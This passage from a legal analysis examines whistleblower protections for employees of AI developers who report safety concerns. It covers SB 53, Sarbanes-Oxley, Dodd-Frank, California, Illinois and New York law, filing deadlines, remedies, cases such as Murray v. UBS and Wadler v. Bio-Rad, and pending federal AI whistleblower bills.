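To be protected under Dodd-Frank, an employee must report to the SEC. Under SB 53, the recipient inside the company must have authority over the researcher or be "another covered employee". The evaluator's staff don't qualify, even if the developer gives them the same access to its systems as employees. Section 1102.5 similarly requires the recipient to be "another employee" or a public body. It protects a disclosure "regardless of whether" making it is part of the employee's job. That would help someone like Korbak, who said that talking to METR was his job, but only if the disclosure went to one of those recipients.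 In New York, a "supervisor" must belong to the employer's organization.

The researcher's best argument is under Section 806, if the developer is publicly listed. That section covers a person "working for the employer" with authority to investigate misconduct, and a company that hires an evaluator to examine an incident has arguably given the evaluator that authority. The researcher could compare the evaluator to an outside auditor or lawyer. The company would reply that an independent evaluator does not work for the company it is examining, and that its job is to test models or explain accidents rather than investigate fraud. The researcher's argument is weaker if the company hired the evaluator only to test a model before release.

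An evaluator that is part of the federal government would be a "federal authority" under SB 53, but Section 806 would also require it to be a regulatory or law enforcement agency. A foreign government's evaluator would not qualify under either law.

If a private evaluator passes the researcher's information to the SEC, the researcher could argue under Section 806 that they caused it to reach a federal agency. The Boeing auditors made a similar argument about giving information to a newspaper, and lost. An evaluator that has agreed to report serious violations to a regulator is a more direct route than a newspaper, but a court might not agree.

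This leaves a gap in a system that relies increasingly on outside evaluators. According to Koch, working with an outside evaluator was one of the four commitments in the accord that AI companies reached with the White House in September 2026. Companies have good reasons to control what their staff tell an evaluator, since the conversation may involve trade secrets or security weaknesses. But these are better reasons for setting written limits than for leaving employees to guess what they may share.

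Employees who work with evaluators can reduce their risk by getting written approval for what they may share, and by reporting any serious concern to a manager or regulator on the same day they discuss it with an evaluator. The report does not make that conversation protected. If the company then fires the employee, it may say that it acted only because of the conversation, and the employee will have to show that the protected report also played a part.

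## Bringing a claim after retaliation

The researcher fired on January 20, 2027, may have several claims, each with its own deadline and place to file. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Dodd-Frank and California law could all apply if the developer is publicly traded and the researcher had already told a manager and written to the SEC and California's Attorney General about the missing test result.

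### Where to file, and by when

Section 806 has the shortest deadline. Under the U.S. Code, the employee must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days of the retaliation or of learning about it. The period normally starts when the company announces its decision, so an employee who hears in January that the job will end in March should count from January.

OSHA, the Labor Department agency that handles these complaints, first checks that the complaint meets the law's minimum requirements. According to Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, investigators then ask the employer for its position, let the employee rebut it, review documents and may interview witnesses. They sometimes try to arrange a settlement. In a Section 806 case, either side has 30 days to object to OSHA's findings and ask for a hearing before an administrative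 law judge. Further appeals go to the department's Administrative Review Board and then to a federal appeals court.

The employee can also move the case to a federal trial court if the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days of the complaint and the employee has not delayed the case in bad faith. The court considers the case afresh, and either side can ask for a jury. If OSHA dismisses the complaint early and the employee does not object within the 30 days, the dismissal becomes final and the employee can lose the right to go to court.

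An employee files a Dodd-Frank claim directly in federal court. The statute bars suits brought more than six years after the violation, or more than three years after the employee knew or should have known the important facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. An employee who knows the facts on the day of the firing can safely rely only on the three-year limit, although lawyers often quote the six-year figure.

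California also lets employees sue without going to an agency first. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued in Santa Clara County, according to Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026). He alleges that the company fired him after he repeatedly warned its leaders that its chatbot, Grok, posed discrimination and public safety risks. Employees who cannot afford a lawyer can instead complain to the state's Labor Commissioner within one year.

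SB 53's section on retaliation sets no deadline for filing a lawsuit. California's general three-year limit for claims created by statute applies to Section 1102.5 and probably to SB 53 too. The public-policy claim has a two-year limit, as does a claim under New York's Labor Law 740.

| File by | Claim |
|---|---|
| July 19, 2027 | Section 806 complaint to the Labor Department |
| January 20, 2028 | Complaint to California's Labor Commissioner, and probably any suit for a civil penalty under Section 1102.5 |
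| January 20, 2029 | California public-policy suit |
| January 20, 2030 | Suits under Section 1102.5, Dodd-Frank and probably SB 53 |

The researcher has good reason to file the Section 806 complaint early. If the Labor Department receives it on February 1, 2027, and has issued no final decision by the start of August, the researcher can then go to federal court and bring the other claims in the same lawsuit. Filing the complaint on the last day allowed would push that date to the middle of January 2028. Filing with the department does not pause the deadlines for the other claims.

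### Forced arbitration

Many employment contracts require employees to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Section 806 makes such an agreement unenforceable for claims under that section if the employee signed it before the dispute arose. It also bars employers from requiring employees, by contract or policy, to waive their rights in advance, though courts have generally let employees settle a claim they already have.

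Congress used the Dodd-Frank Act to add these rules to Sarbanes-Oxley, but did not add them to Dodd-Frank's own section on SEC whistleblowers. Two federal appeals courts, in *Khazin v. TD Ameritrade* (2014) and *Daly v. Citigroup* (2019), have concluded that employers can force Dodd-Frank retaliation claims into arbitration. The employee in *Daly* also lost her Section 806 claim because she had not gone to the Labor Department first.

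SB 53's whistleblower section, as published by FindLaw, does not mention arbitration. A ban on arbitration agreements might not have helped much, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides most state laws that single them out. A researcher who had signed such an agreement could end up arguing the Section 806 claim before a jury and the Dodd-Frank and California claims in private arbitration. An employee of a private developer usually has no Section 806 claim, so the whole case might go to an arbitrator. Arbitrators' decisions do not set binding precedent for courts and often stay confidential. Open questions about SB 53, such as whether an outside director can receive a protected report, may therefore take years to reach a judge.

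### Proving that the report contributed to the firing

An employee suing under Section 806 must show that four things are more likely than not: the employee made a protected report, the employer knew about it, the employee suffered harm such as a dismissal, and the report was a "contributing factor" in that harm. A report is a contributing factor if it helped bring about the employer's decision, even if other causes mattered more.

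If the employee succeeds, the employer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing without the report. This higher standard requires the employer to show that its claim is highly probable.

Suppose the developer was cutting one job from a team of two and says it chose the researcher for weak performance, but an email shows that the manager also resented the researcher's report to the SEC. The email could establish that the report was a contributing factor, even if the performance concerns were real. The company would then have to prove that it would have chosen the researcher anyway. A ranking from before the report that placed the researcher last would help the company, while a ranking written afterwards would be much less persuasive.

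SB 53 uses the same two steps. Its test is whether an activity "proscribed" by the section contributed to the employer's action, but that word is a drafting slip, because the section protects reporting. Section 1102.5 has the same framework and the same slip, and the California Supreme Court applied that framework without difficulty in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022).

Dodd-Frank's section does not adopt this framework, so an employee may have to prove that the company would not have fired them without the report. California's public-policy claim usually requires proof that the report was a substantial motivating reason for the firing. An employee with a Section 806 claim therefore has reason to keep it even when another law would allow a larger award.

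### Murray v. UBS

Trevor Murray's case against the bank UBS shows how much can depend on the definition of a contributing factor. Murray joined UBS in 2011 to write research on securities backed by commercial mortgages. SEC rules required him to write it independently of the bank's traders. In December 2011 and January 2012 he told his supervisor, Michael Schumacher, that two traders were pressing him to publish reports that supported their business strategies.

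Schumacher told Murray to keep the trading desk happy. Schumacher had given Murray a strong performance review, but between Murray's two reports he suggested to his own boss that UBS either fire Murray or transfer him to the desk, where he would not have to be independent. The desk would not take him, and UBS fired him about a month after the second report.

A jury awarded Murray $903,300. UBS appealed, and in 2022 the Second Circuit threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told jurors that they had to find "retaliatory intent". That decision conflicted with rulings by the Fifth and Ninth Circuits. In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed it in an opinion by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, summarized in ABA Banking Journal.

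The Court held that an employee does not have to show that the employer was hostile to whistleblowers. An employer that moves someone out of a job because of a protected report can break the law even if it sincerely thinks the person will be happier elsewhere. The employee must still show that the employer treated them worse because of the report. Justice Samuel Alito stressed in a concurrence that the decision did not remove intent from the statute altogether.

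The ruling matters for employees because hostility is hard to prove. Managers seldom write that they want to punish a whistleblower, and they may sincerely describe the person as disruptive or a poor fit. If the supposed disruption was the report itself, that description can support the employee's claim.

Murray still did not receive his money, because the Second Circuit held in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), by two votes to one, that the jury instruction was too broad. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. The Supreme Court had not ruled on that wording.

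Judge Michael Park wrote that the words "tended to" could let jurors find for Murray because whistleblowing generally leads to firings, even if it had not led to his. The words "affect in any way" might cover a report that changed only how the firing happened. Park gave the example of a company that consults a lawyer about the risk of a lawsuit before dismissing a whistleblower for unrelated reasons. A contributing factor must "actually cause or help cause" the decision.

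Judge Myrna Pérez dissented, arguing that no reasonable juror would have misunderstood the instruction. During deliberations, the jurors had asked whether "UBS" meant only the person who made the final decision or also people who contributed informally, for instance by not fighting for Murray. Pérez thought the question showed that they were considering the decision to fire Murray, not whistleblowers in general. The question is good evidence of what these jurors understood. The majority answered that the trial judge had called the case one of the closest she had seen, so even a small error could have changed the result.

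Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the ruling also relieved UBS of $1.77 million in legal bills. Murray asked the Supreme Court to hear the case again, and his petition, *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2025), listed eight appeals courts as using the definition the Second Circuit had rejected. The Court declined on November 24, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog, leaving Murray without a judgment in his favor nearly 14 years after he was fired.

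The Second Circuit has also used the contributing-factor test for railroad workers since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision. Under its ruling in *Ziparo v. CSX Transportation*, the test is whether the protected activity, alone or with other factors, contributed to the company's action. That wording would probably serve most employees as well as the broader definition, since few have only evidence of a tendency. A lawyer for an employee in New York would do better to request the narrower instruction, because a verdict based on the broader one may not survive an appeal. The Ninth Circuit, which would hear the researcher's appeal, is among the courts that have used the broader definition.

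### The January 2026 firing at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, in January 2026. *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* (Landymore) reports that she had opposed the company's decision to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI says it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that almost nobody could prove the firing was retaliation.

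The public evidence does not establish why OpenAI fired the executive. In a lawsuit, an executive in this position would first have to show that her objections were protected activity, which is difficult if the planned product was lawful. She could then try to prove that they contributed to the firing, even if the discrimination complaint did too. The company might present evidence that a complaint predated her objections, or that it had fired her colleagues for similar conduct. Dismissal soon after an objection can support an inference of retaliation, but the timing is weaker evidence when another event from the same period could explain the dismissal.

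### Getting the job back before trial

SB 53 lets a covered employee ask a state court for a temporary order while the case continues. Ordinary requests for such orders usually fail in employment cases because the employee must show harm that money cannot repair, and a court can award lost pay later. Under SB 53, the court must issue appropriate relief if there is "reasonable cause" to believe a violation has occurred. It must also consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other covered employees from using their rights.

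The order remains in force while the company appeals, but it does not prevent the company from disciplining or dismissing the employee for unrelated conduct. Section 1102.5 has similar rules, so employees outside the safety team can use this route after reporting a violation of law.

An early order might let the researcher return to work before the model's release instead of winning damages years afterwards. A judge could still hesitate to make the company restore access to its most sensitive systems, and might order it only to resume paying the researcher's salary.

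Section 806 also allows OSHA to order early reinstatement if it finds reasonable cause, and the company's objection does not suspend the order. But federal courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce these preliminary orders, so California's procedure is more dependable.

### What the employee can recover

Suppose the researcher earned $400,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months, losing $600,000 in salary. Section 806 awards that amount as back pay, and Dodd-Frank doubles it to $1.2 million. The table compares the other remedies.

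| Remedy | Section 806 | Dodd-Frank | California law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back pay | $600,000 | $1.2 million | $600,000 |
| Interest on back pay | Yes | Yes | Generally |
| Reinstatement | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Emotional distress and harm to reputation | Appeals courts have allowed it | Not on the statute's list | Yes |
| Punitive damages | No | No | Possible on a public-policy claim |
| Civil penalty paid to the employee | No | No | Up to $10,000 under Section 1102.5 |
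| Attorney's fees | Yes | Yes | Yes under SB 53 and Section 1102.5 |

The researcher cannot add the back-pay figures together, because courts do not compensate the same loss twice. Income from a new job would also normally reduce the award, so skilled AI staff who find work quickly could have small claims. If the researcher found an equally well-paid job after two months, the lost salary would be about $67,000, or $133,000 when doubled.

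Equity can matter more than salary at an AI company. *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a law firm's page on Kim's case, notes that damages can include stock an employee forfeits on dismissal. If the researcher also lost $1 million in shares and the court counted them as back pay, the Section 806 figure would rise to $1.6 million and the Dodd-Frank figure to $3.2 million. The company would probably contest the value of the shares and whether the doubling applies to them.

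Attorney's fees can determine whether a case is worth bringing. Murray's legal bills were almost twice his award, so if he had paid them himself, he would have lost money despite winning.

### Wadler v. Bio-Rad

Sanford Wadler's case shows how the choice of claims can decide what an employee keeps after winning at trial. Wadler had been general counsel of Bio-Rad, a listed company that makes laboratory and medical products, for nearly 25 years. In 2009 the company's auditors found possible bribery by its salesmen in Vietnam and Thailand. An outside lawyer, hired on Wadler's recommendation, later found evidence of violations in those countries and in Russia. In China, the lawyer found warning signs, including very high unexplained commissions, but no proof of improper payments.

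In 2012 a separate audit found that Bio-Rad owed a licensor about $30 million in royalties because it could not produce sales records, mostly for China. Wadler and a colleague tried to get the records. They heard about a scheme to pad shipments with free products, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Wadler v. Bio-Rad Laboratories* (2019). Wadler obtained about 160 sets of sales documents, 30% of which fit that pattern. He also learned that contracts with Chinese distributors lacked the required anti-bribery terms.

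Wadler testified that he had told the chief executive, Norman Schwartz, about the possible bribery and that Schwartz said he would do nothing. On February 8, 2013, Wadler raised his concerns in a memo to the board's audit committee. He wrote that senior managers must have known about the practices, and recommended an investigation and a report to the government.

The committee let Wadler hire the law firm Davis Polk to investigate. Its chairman told Schwartz about the memo on February 20. Two days later, Schwartz told the head of human resources that Wadler had been "acting a little bizarre lately" and that he might put Wadler on leave. By March, Schwartz was "entirely frustrated" with Wadler but wanted to keep him until Bio-Rad had settled with the government over the other countries.

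Davis Polk told the board on June 4 that it had found no evidence of bribery violations in China. Schwartz fired Wadler three days later. Bio-Rad eventually paid $55 million over its conduct in Vietnam, Thailand and Russia, but paid nothing over its conduct in China.

Wadler sued Bio-Rad and Schwartz in 2015. At the trial in early 2017, the company argued that he had been hostile and erratic and had written the memo to protect his job. It relied on a critical performance review dated April 2013, but Shearman & Sterling notes that the file's metadata showed it was created that July, after the firing. The audit committee's chairman testified that Wadler "did a terrific job" by reporting his concerns. The jury deliberated for three hours, according to Buckley, and found for Wadler on every claim.

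The jury awarded him $2.96 million for lost pay and stock. The judge had ruled in 2015 that Dodd-Frank covered internal reports, so he doubled this to $5.92 million under that law. The jury also awarded $5 million in punitive damages against the company on the public-policy claim, for a total of $10.92 million plus interest. MassDevice reported another $3.5 million for his legal fees.

The Supreme Court decided *Digital Realty* while the appeal was pending. Wadler had not reported to the SEC, so in February 2019 the Ninth Circuit ordered judgment for Bio-Rad and Schwartz on the Dodd-Frank claim. The ruling eliminated the doubling of his award, which had added about $2.96 million plus interest.

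The Ninth Circuit also set aside the Section 806 verdict because the trial judge had told the jury that the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the anti-bribery law, counted as a "rule or regulation" of the SEC. The court held that this phrase covers agency rules, not statutes passed by Congress. But an SEC rule does forbid falsifying company records, and the court found enough evidence for a jury to decide that Wadler reasonably believed Bio-Rad had broken it. He did not have to investigate fully before reporting, and Davis Polk's later findings did not defeat the claim. The court left the trial judge to consider whether a new trial was necessary.

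The court upheld the public-policy claim, along with the damages awarded on it, because the claim did not depend on Section 806. The jury had found that Bio-Rad fired Wadler for reporting what he reasonably believed were violations of the anti-bribery law.

| Award | After the trial | After the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Lost pay and stock | $2.96 million | $2.96 million |
| Dodd-Frank doubling | $2.96 million | Nothing |
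| Punitive damages | $5 million | $5 million |
| Total before interest | $10.92 million | $7.96 million |

Only the company owed the remaining $7.96 million, because Wadler had not brought the public-policy claim against Schwartz.

The result is encouraging for employees who report to directors, because the public-policy claim has no statutory list of recipients. However, the Ninth Circuit only assumed that the anti-bribery law could support such a claim, because Bio-Rad had not disputed it. The researcher would rely on SB 53 rather than the anti-bribery law. Punitive damages require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Most employees cannot expect an award like Wadler's, because few will have evidence as strong as a backdated review.

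### How often Labor Department complaints succeed

In fiscal year 2023, the most recent year with official figures by outcome, OSHA reached 114 determinations on Sarbanes-Oxley complaints and found in the employee's favor in two. The next table also gives totals for the six years from 2018 to 2023.

| Outcome | 2023 | 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the employee | 2 (1.8%) | 9 (1.1%) |
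| Settlement | 17 (14.9%) | 156 (19.4%) |
| Dismissal | 73 (64.0%) | 466 (58.0%) |
| Employee moved the case to federal court | 12 (10.5%) | 89 (11.1%) |
| Withdrawal | 10 (8.8%) | 83 (10.3%) |
| All determinations | 114 | 803 |

About one employee in six therefore got a favorable finding or a settlement in 2023, and about one in five over the six years. Settlements are a rough measure of success, because OSHA's table does not show what the employees received. The figures also leave out what happened to those who went to court, where strong cases with good lawyers may be more common. Dismissals include complaints that failed on a technical point, such as a missed deadline or a company the law does not cover, so the dismissal rate does not show how many employers acted lawfully.

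OSHA accepted 3,352 retaliation complaints for investigation under all its statutes in fiscal year 2025, compared with a yearly average of 3,027 from 2018 to 2023. Its whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, but it still reduced the average age of its open investigations to 151 days. That is shorter than the 180-day wait for federal court, but it is how long unfinished cases have been open, not how long a case takes from start to finish.

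The administration's fiscal 2027 budget request proposed moving enforcement of 24 of OSHA's 25 whistleblower laws, along with 38 employees, to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* lists Sarbanes-Oxley among the laws affected. The move would change who investigates a complaint but not the 180-day deadline for filing one, which only Congress can change.

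### California's $10,000 penalty

Section 1102.5 adds a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, paid to the employee. SB 53's section on retaliation does not set a penalty amount. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the level above which a frontier developer counts as large, $10,000 is 0.002% of a year's revenue.

The penalty alone would hardly deter such a company from firing someone to protect a product release. Even the researcher's $600,000 in back pay equals only about ten and a half hours of the company's revenue.

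Other remedies are stronger. Punitive damages as large as Wadler's would equal 1% of such a company's annual revenue, and a court order under SB 53 could return the employee to work while the release is still under discussion. A lawsuit can also bring the company's test records and internal messages into open court, unless an arbitration agreement keeps the case private.

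## Judging the bills and new state laws

Bills before Congress would double an AI employee's back pay and let a jury hear the case, even if the employment contract requires arbitration. They leave open whether a report to an outside director is protected. Illinois addresses that question explicitly in a general whistleblower law rather than in the frontier AI law it passed in 2026.

### Illinois

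Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, legislators modeled much of the law on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 315 protects covered employees who raise safety concerns, and large frontier developers must give them an anonymous reporting process with monthly updates.

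California's SB 53 already requires an internal reporting process, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the Illinois process as an improvement on California's approach. Illinois may require less. The law firm describes what officers and directors receive each quarter as "summaries", while California's text refers to the disclosures and responses themselves. Covered employees in Illinois can also use the state attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline.

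The remedy for employees is less certain. The bill's synopsis in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* mentions civil penalties and says the law creates no private right of action. If that limit applies to the sections on employees, someone fired for a report could not sue under SB 315 and would depend on the state to enforce it.

That employee could turn to the Illinois Whistleblower Act, which covers every industry. Since January 2025 it has protected reports to a supervisor, a principal officer or a "board member". The employee must believe in good faith that the employer's conduct breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. An employee who faces retaliation can sue. If the hypothetical researcher worked in Chicago, this law would protect the letter to the chair of the safety committee, without any dispute over whether an outside director "works for"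 the company. The law also protects reports to a supervisor at an organization under contract to the employer, if that supervisor tells the employer about the report. That might cover some reports to an outside evaluator, which the federal and California laws probably do not protect.

### New York

The RAISE Act "lacks whistleblower provisions entirely", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. It therefore gives employees in New York no anonymous channel to directors and no special notice of their rights.

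New York employees still have Labor Law 740, which protects reports of dangers as well as violations, and the RAISE Act gives them more violations to report. Developers in New York and Illinois must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. An engineer who tells a supervisor that the company has missed the 72-hour deadline is reporting a breach of law, so Labor Law 740 applies. The lack of an anonymous channel matters most to employees who will speak only if they can stay anonymous.

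### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors at both private and listed companies. It would not limit protection to safety staff or require that a reported risk threaten a minimum number of deaths.

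The bill covers employees' reports of violations of federal law connected with AI, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, and failures "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

The security category closely matches Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's directors about foreign theft. He would not have needed to identify a law the company had broken or estimate how many people a thief could kill with a stolen model. The company could still have disputed whether the bill covered the research secrets he mentioned, because it defines the technology as an "artificial system" and a research idea is not obviously one.

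The bill's text covers reports of a failure to respond to a danger, although Sayidali and colleagues describe it as protecting employees who disclose a danger. Suppose an engineer discovers that a model can disable a hospital's equipment and tells a manager the same day. The company could claim that it had not failed to respond, because nobody had yet had a chance to. The engineer might reply that releasing the model without testing for this danger was itself a failure. Congress could avoid this argument by protecting reports of the danger itself, as New York does. The researcher would have less trouble, because the company knew about the test result and left it out of its safety report.

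The bill's list of internal recipients follows Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, with two changes. The list covers a supervisor, or another individual "working for the employer" whom the employee reasonably believes can investigate or end the misconduct or "take any other action" to address it. An employee who misjudges a compliance officer's powers would therefore still be protected if the mistake was reasonable. But the bill makes no such allowance for a mistake about whether the person works for the employer. It does not mention directors, and an outside director would raise the same doubt as under Section 806.

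Under the bill, employees could report externally to the Attorney General, an appropriate regulatory official, a member or committee of Congress, or a regulatory or law enforcement agency. Unlike Section 806, the bill does not require the agency to be federal, so a report to California's Attorney General would probably qualify.

An employee who won would get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensatory damages and legal fees. The researcher would get the same doubled back pay as under Dodd-Frank, without having to report to the SEC. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

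Before going to court, the employee would have to complain to the Labor Department within 90 days, under the rules of AIR 21, the aviation whistleblower law. The bill's longer limits, of three and six years, apply only to the later lawsuit. A researcher fired on January 20, 2027, would have until April 20 to file, three months less than under Section 806. An employee who noticed only the six-year limit could miss the first deadline and lose a good claim, much as Paul Somers lost his under Sarbanes-Oxley.

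In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered a version of the bill as Senate Amendment 6115 to the annual defense authorization bill. Sayidali and colleagues call its protections "nearly identical" to the original's. If so, the amendment covers reports to the same recipients and leaves the same doubt about outside directors. They also say the amendment adds contractors, but the 2025 bill already covers them.

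### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on June 4, 2026. Its retaliation section copies much of Grassley's bill, including the recipients of protected reports, the double back pay and the ban on forced arbitration. Like his bill, it does not mention directors.

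The main difference is what an employee can report. The draft defines an "AI violation" as a breach of federal law and omits the danger and security categories, so it would probably not cover Aschenbrenner's memo.

The draft also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the civil service law, one of which lets federal employees report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A private employee who reports a danger that breaks no law would have only one argument left, that this provision might extend the danger standard to private employees too. A company would object that those paragraphs concern government employees, and the sponsors' description of the draft supports the company. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan mentions only employees and contractors who report "a violation of federal AI law". If the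 sponsors want to protect reports of danger, they should write that into the definition.

The table compares the two proposals with SB 53.

| Question | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected? | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and independent contractors | Employees and independent contractors |
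| Can they report a danger if nobody has broken the law? | Yes, above the catastrophic-risk threshold | Yes, if the company failed to respond to it | Uncertain |
| Can they report weak security? | If it creates a catastrophic risk or violates the act | Yes, if someone could steal advanced AI technology | If it violates federal law |
| Is an outside director a protected recipient? | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
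| Must the company run an anonymous channel? | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer | No | No |
| How soon must a fired employee act? | Probably within three years | Within 90 days | Within 90 days |
| How much back pay? | The amount lost | Double | Double |

Trahan's office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would "elevate" leading state laws on retaliation to nationwide standards. This is true for a contractor in Texas, who has little protection now. A covered employee in California would gain a larger award and a jury trial, but could lose protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law if the draft also displaced SB 53.

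### Whether Congress could displace SB 53

The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 most. That seems right for these laws' rules on publishing safety frameworks, but it is less clear for SB 53's ban on retaliation.

The draft defines development as what a developer does to a model before release, such as training it or deciding whether it meets safety thresholds. Firing an employee doesn't fit that definition. In the company's favor, SB 53's ban applies only to frontier developers, and Trahan's office wrote in a document quoted by ArcaMax that the three state frontier laws would be "federalized" and that whistleblower standards are among those that "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level". The employee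 has the better textual argument, but a judge who gave weight to the sponsors' intentions could side with the company.

Even then, employees could still bring several claims. The draft exempts laws of general applicability and common-law remedies, which should include Section 1102.5, New York's Labor Law 740, the Illinois Whistleblower Act and California's public-policy claim. Section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law, and the draft would require developers to publish risk assessments under federal law, so the researcher could probably still report the missing test result as a violation. Employees would mainly lose SB 53's protection for reporting dangers that break no law and its anonymous channel to directors.

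In July 2026 the same sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). Whitford (2026) reports in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* that the bill responds to critics who thought the earlier draft would override too many state laws. It would block state obligations on outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. Retaliation is not among them, so SB 53's ban on it should survive.

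The bill could still weaken the ban indirectly. If Congress blocked the state's publication and incident rules, covered employees would have fewer violations of SB 53 to report. Similar federal duties would replace some of those rules, but developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks, and the section on state laws has no matching delay. During that year, an employee who found that a company was ignoring its published safety plan might have no current legal duty to cite and would have to show a catastrophic risk instead.

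President Trump also signed an executive order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 2026) treated California as still in the early stages of implementing the law.

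Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Later that year, negotiators left a similar proposal out of the final defense bill despite Trump's support, according to MeriTalk.

### Bills to reverse Digital Realty

Other bills would help employees who report securities violations only inside their companies. In July 2019 the House voted 410 to 12 for the Whistleblower Protection Reform Act, which would have extended Dodd-Frank's protection to them. The Senate never voted on it. In March 2025 Grassley and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the SEC Whistleblower Reform Act, which would do the same and also stop employers from forcing these claims into arbitration.

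Somers, who had told senior managers, would have kept his Dodd-Frank claim under either bill. Sanford Wadler would probably have kept the $2.96 million that the Ninth Circuit's ruling cost him, because he testified that he had warned Bio-Rad's chief executive as well as the audit committee. A researcher who told only an outside director might gain nothing, because the House bill covered reports to a supervisor or another individual "working for the employer", and an outside director may be neither. Grassley's AI bill uses the same phrase.

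One argument against reversal is Ginsburg's reasoning in *Digital Realty* that employees would have less reason to tell the SEC if an internal report earned the same protection. This objection has limited force, because employees would still have to give information to the SEC to collect its rewards. Employers can more persuasively object that an employee of a listed company could ignore Section 806's 180-day deadline and sue under Dodd-Frank years later, when managers have left and memories have faded. Congress could address this by setting a shorter deadline for claims based only on internal reports.

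### Who supports the AI bills, and who objects

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* quotes a letter in which advocacy groups supporting Grassley's bill say that past disclosures were often about conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* places the bill in a long series of laws for particular industries, including nuclear power and aviation.

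Much of the detailed commentary comes from people who work for groups that support whistleblowers. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) wrote their proposed amendments for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, and some of them also wrote the article that calls Grassley's bill the strongest proposal. They want wider protection, so they are more likely to notice gaps in a bill than excessive burdens on employers.

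The bill's text shows two of the gaps that AIWI identifies. An employee who reports a breach of SB 53 has no claim unless the facts also show a federal violation, a security lapse or a failure to respond to a danger. Evaluators may also lack protection, because the bill defines an employer as whoever pays the individual. If a developer cancels a testing firm's contract over a tester's report, the testing firm is the tester's employer and has done nothing wrong.

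Sayidali and colleagues also cite Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who in 2024 risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The bill would have helped him less than the example suggests. It would void a contract that waived his right to report to Congress or a regulator, but he wanted to warn the public, which is not among the recipients the bill lists.

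Employers can object that the bill is too broad. Its definition of artificial intelligence includes systems that learn from data, except for common products such as word processors. A reportable violation can be any breach of federal law "committed during" the use of AI. A warehouse worker who complains that scheduling software has cut overtime pay might therefore qualify for double back pay under a law meant for AI safety. Limiting the federal-law category to safety and security rules would meet that objection without excluding the researcher. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* warns employers that the House draft, which has a similarly broad definition, would directly affect how they treat workers who raise AI concerns.

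The House draft's prospects depend on much more than its employee section. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* says many observers doubted the draft would get out of committee.

### Where the bills stand

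Grassley's bill went to the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee on the day he introduced it, and PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists no progress since. The Great American AI Act was published as a draft for comment. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no later action.

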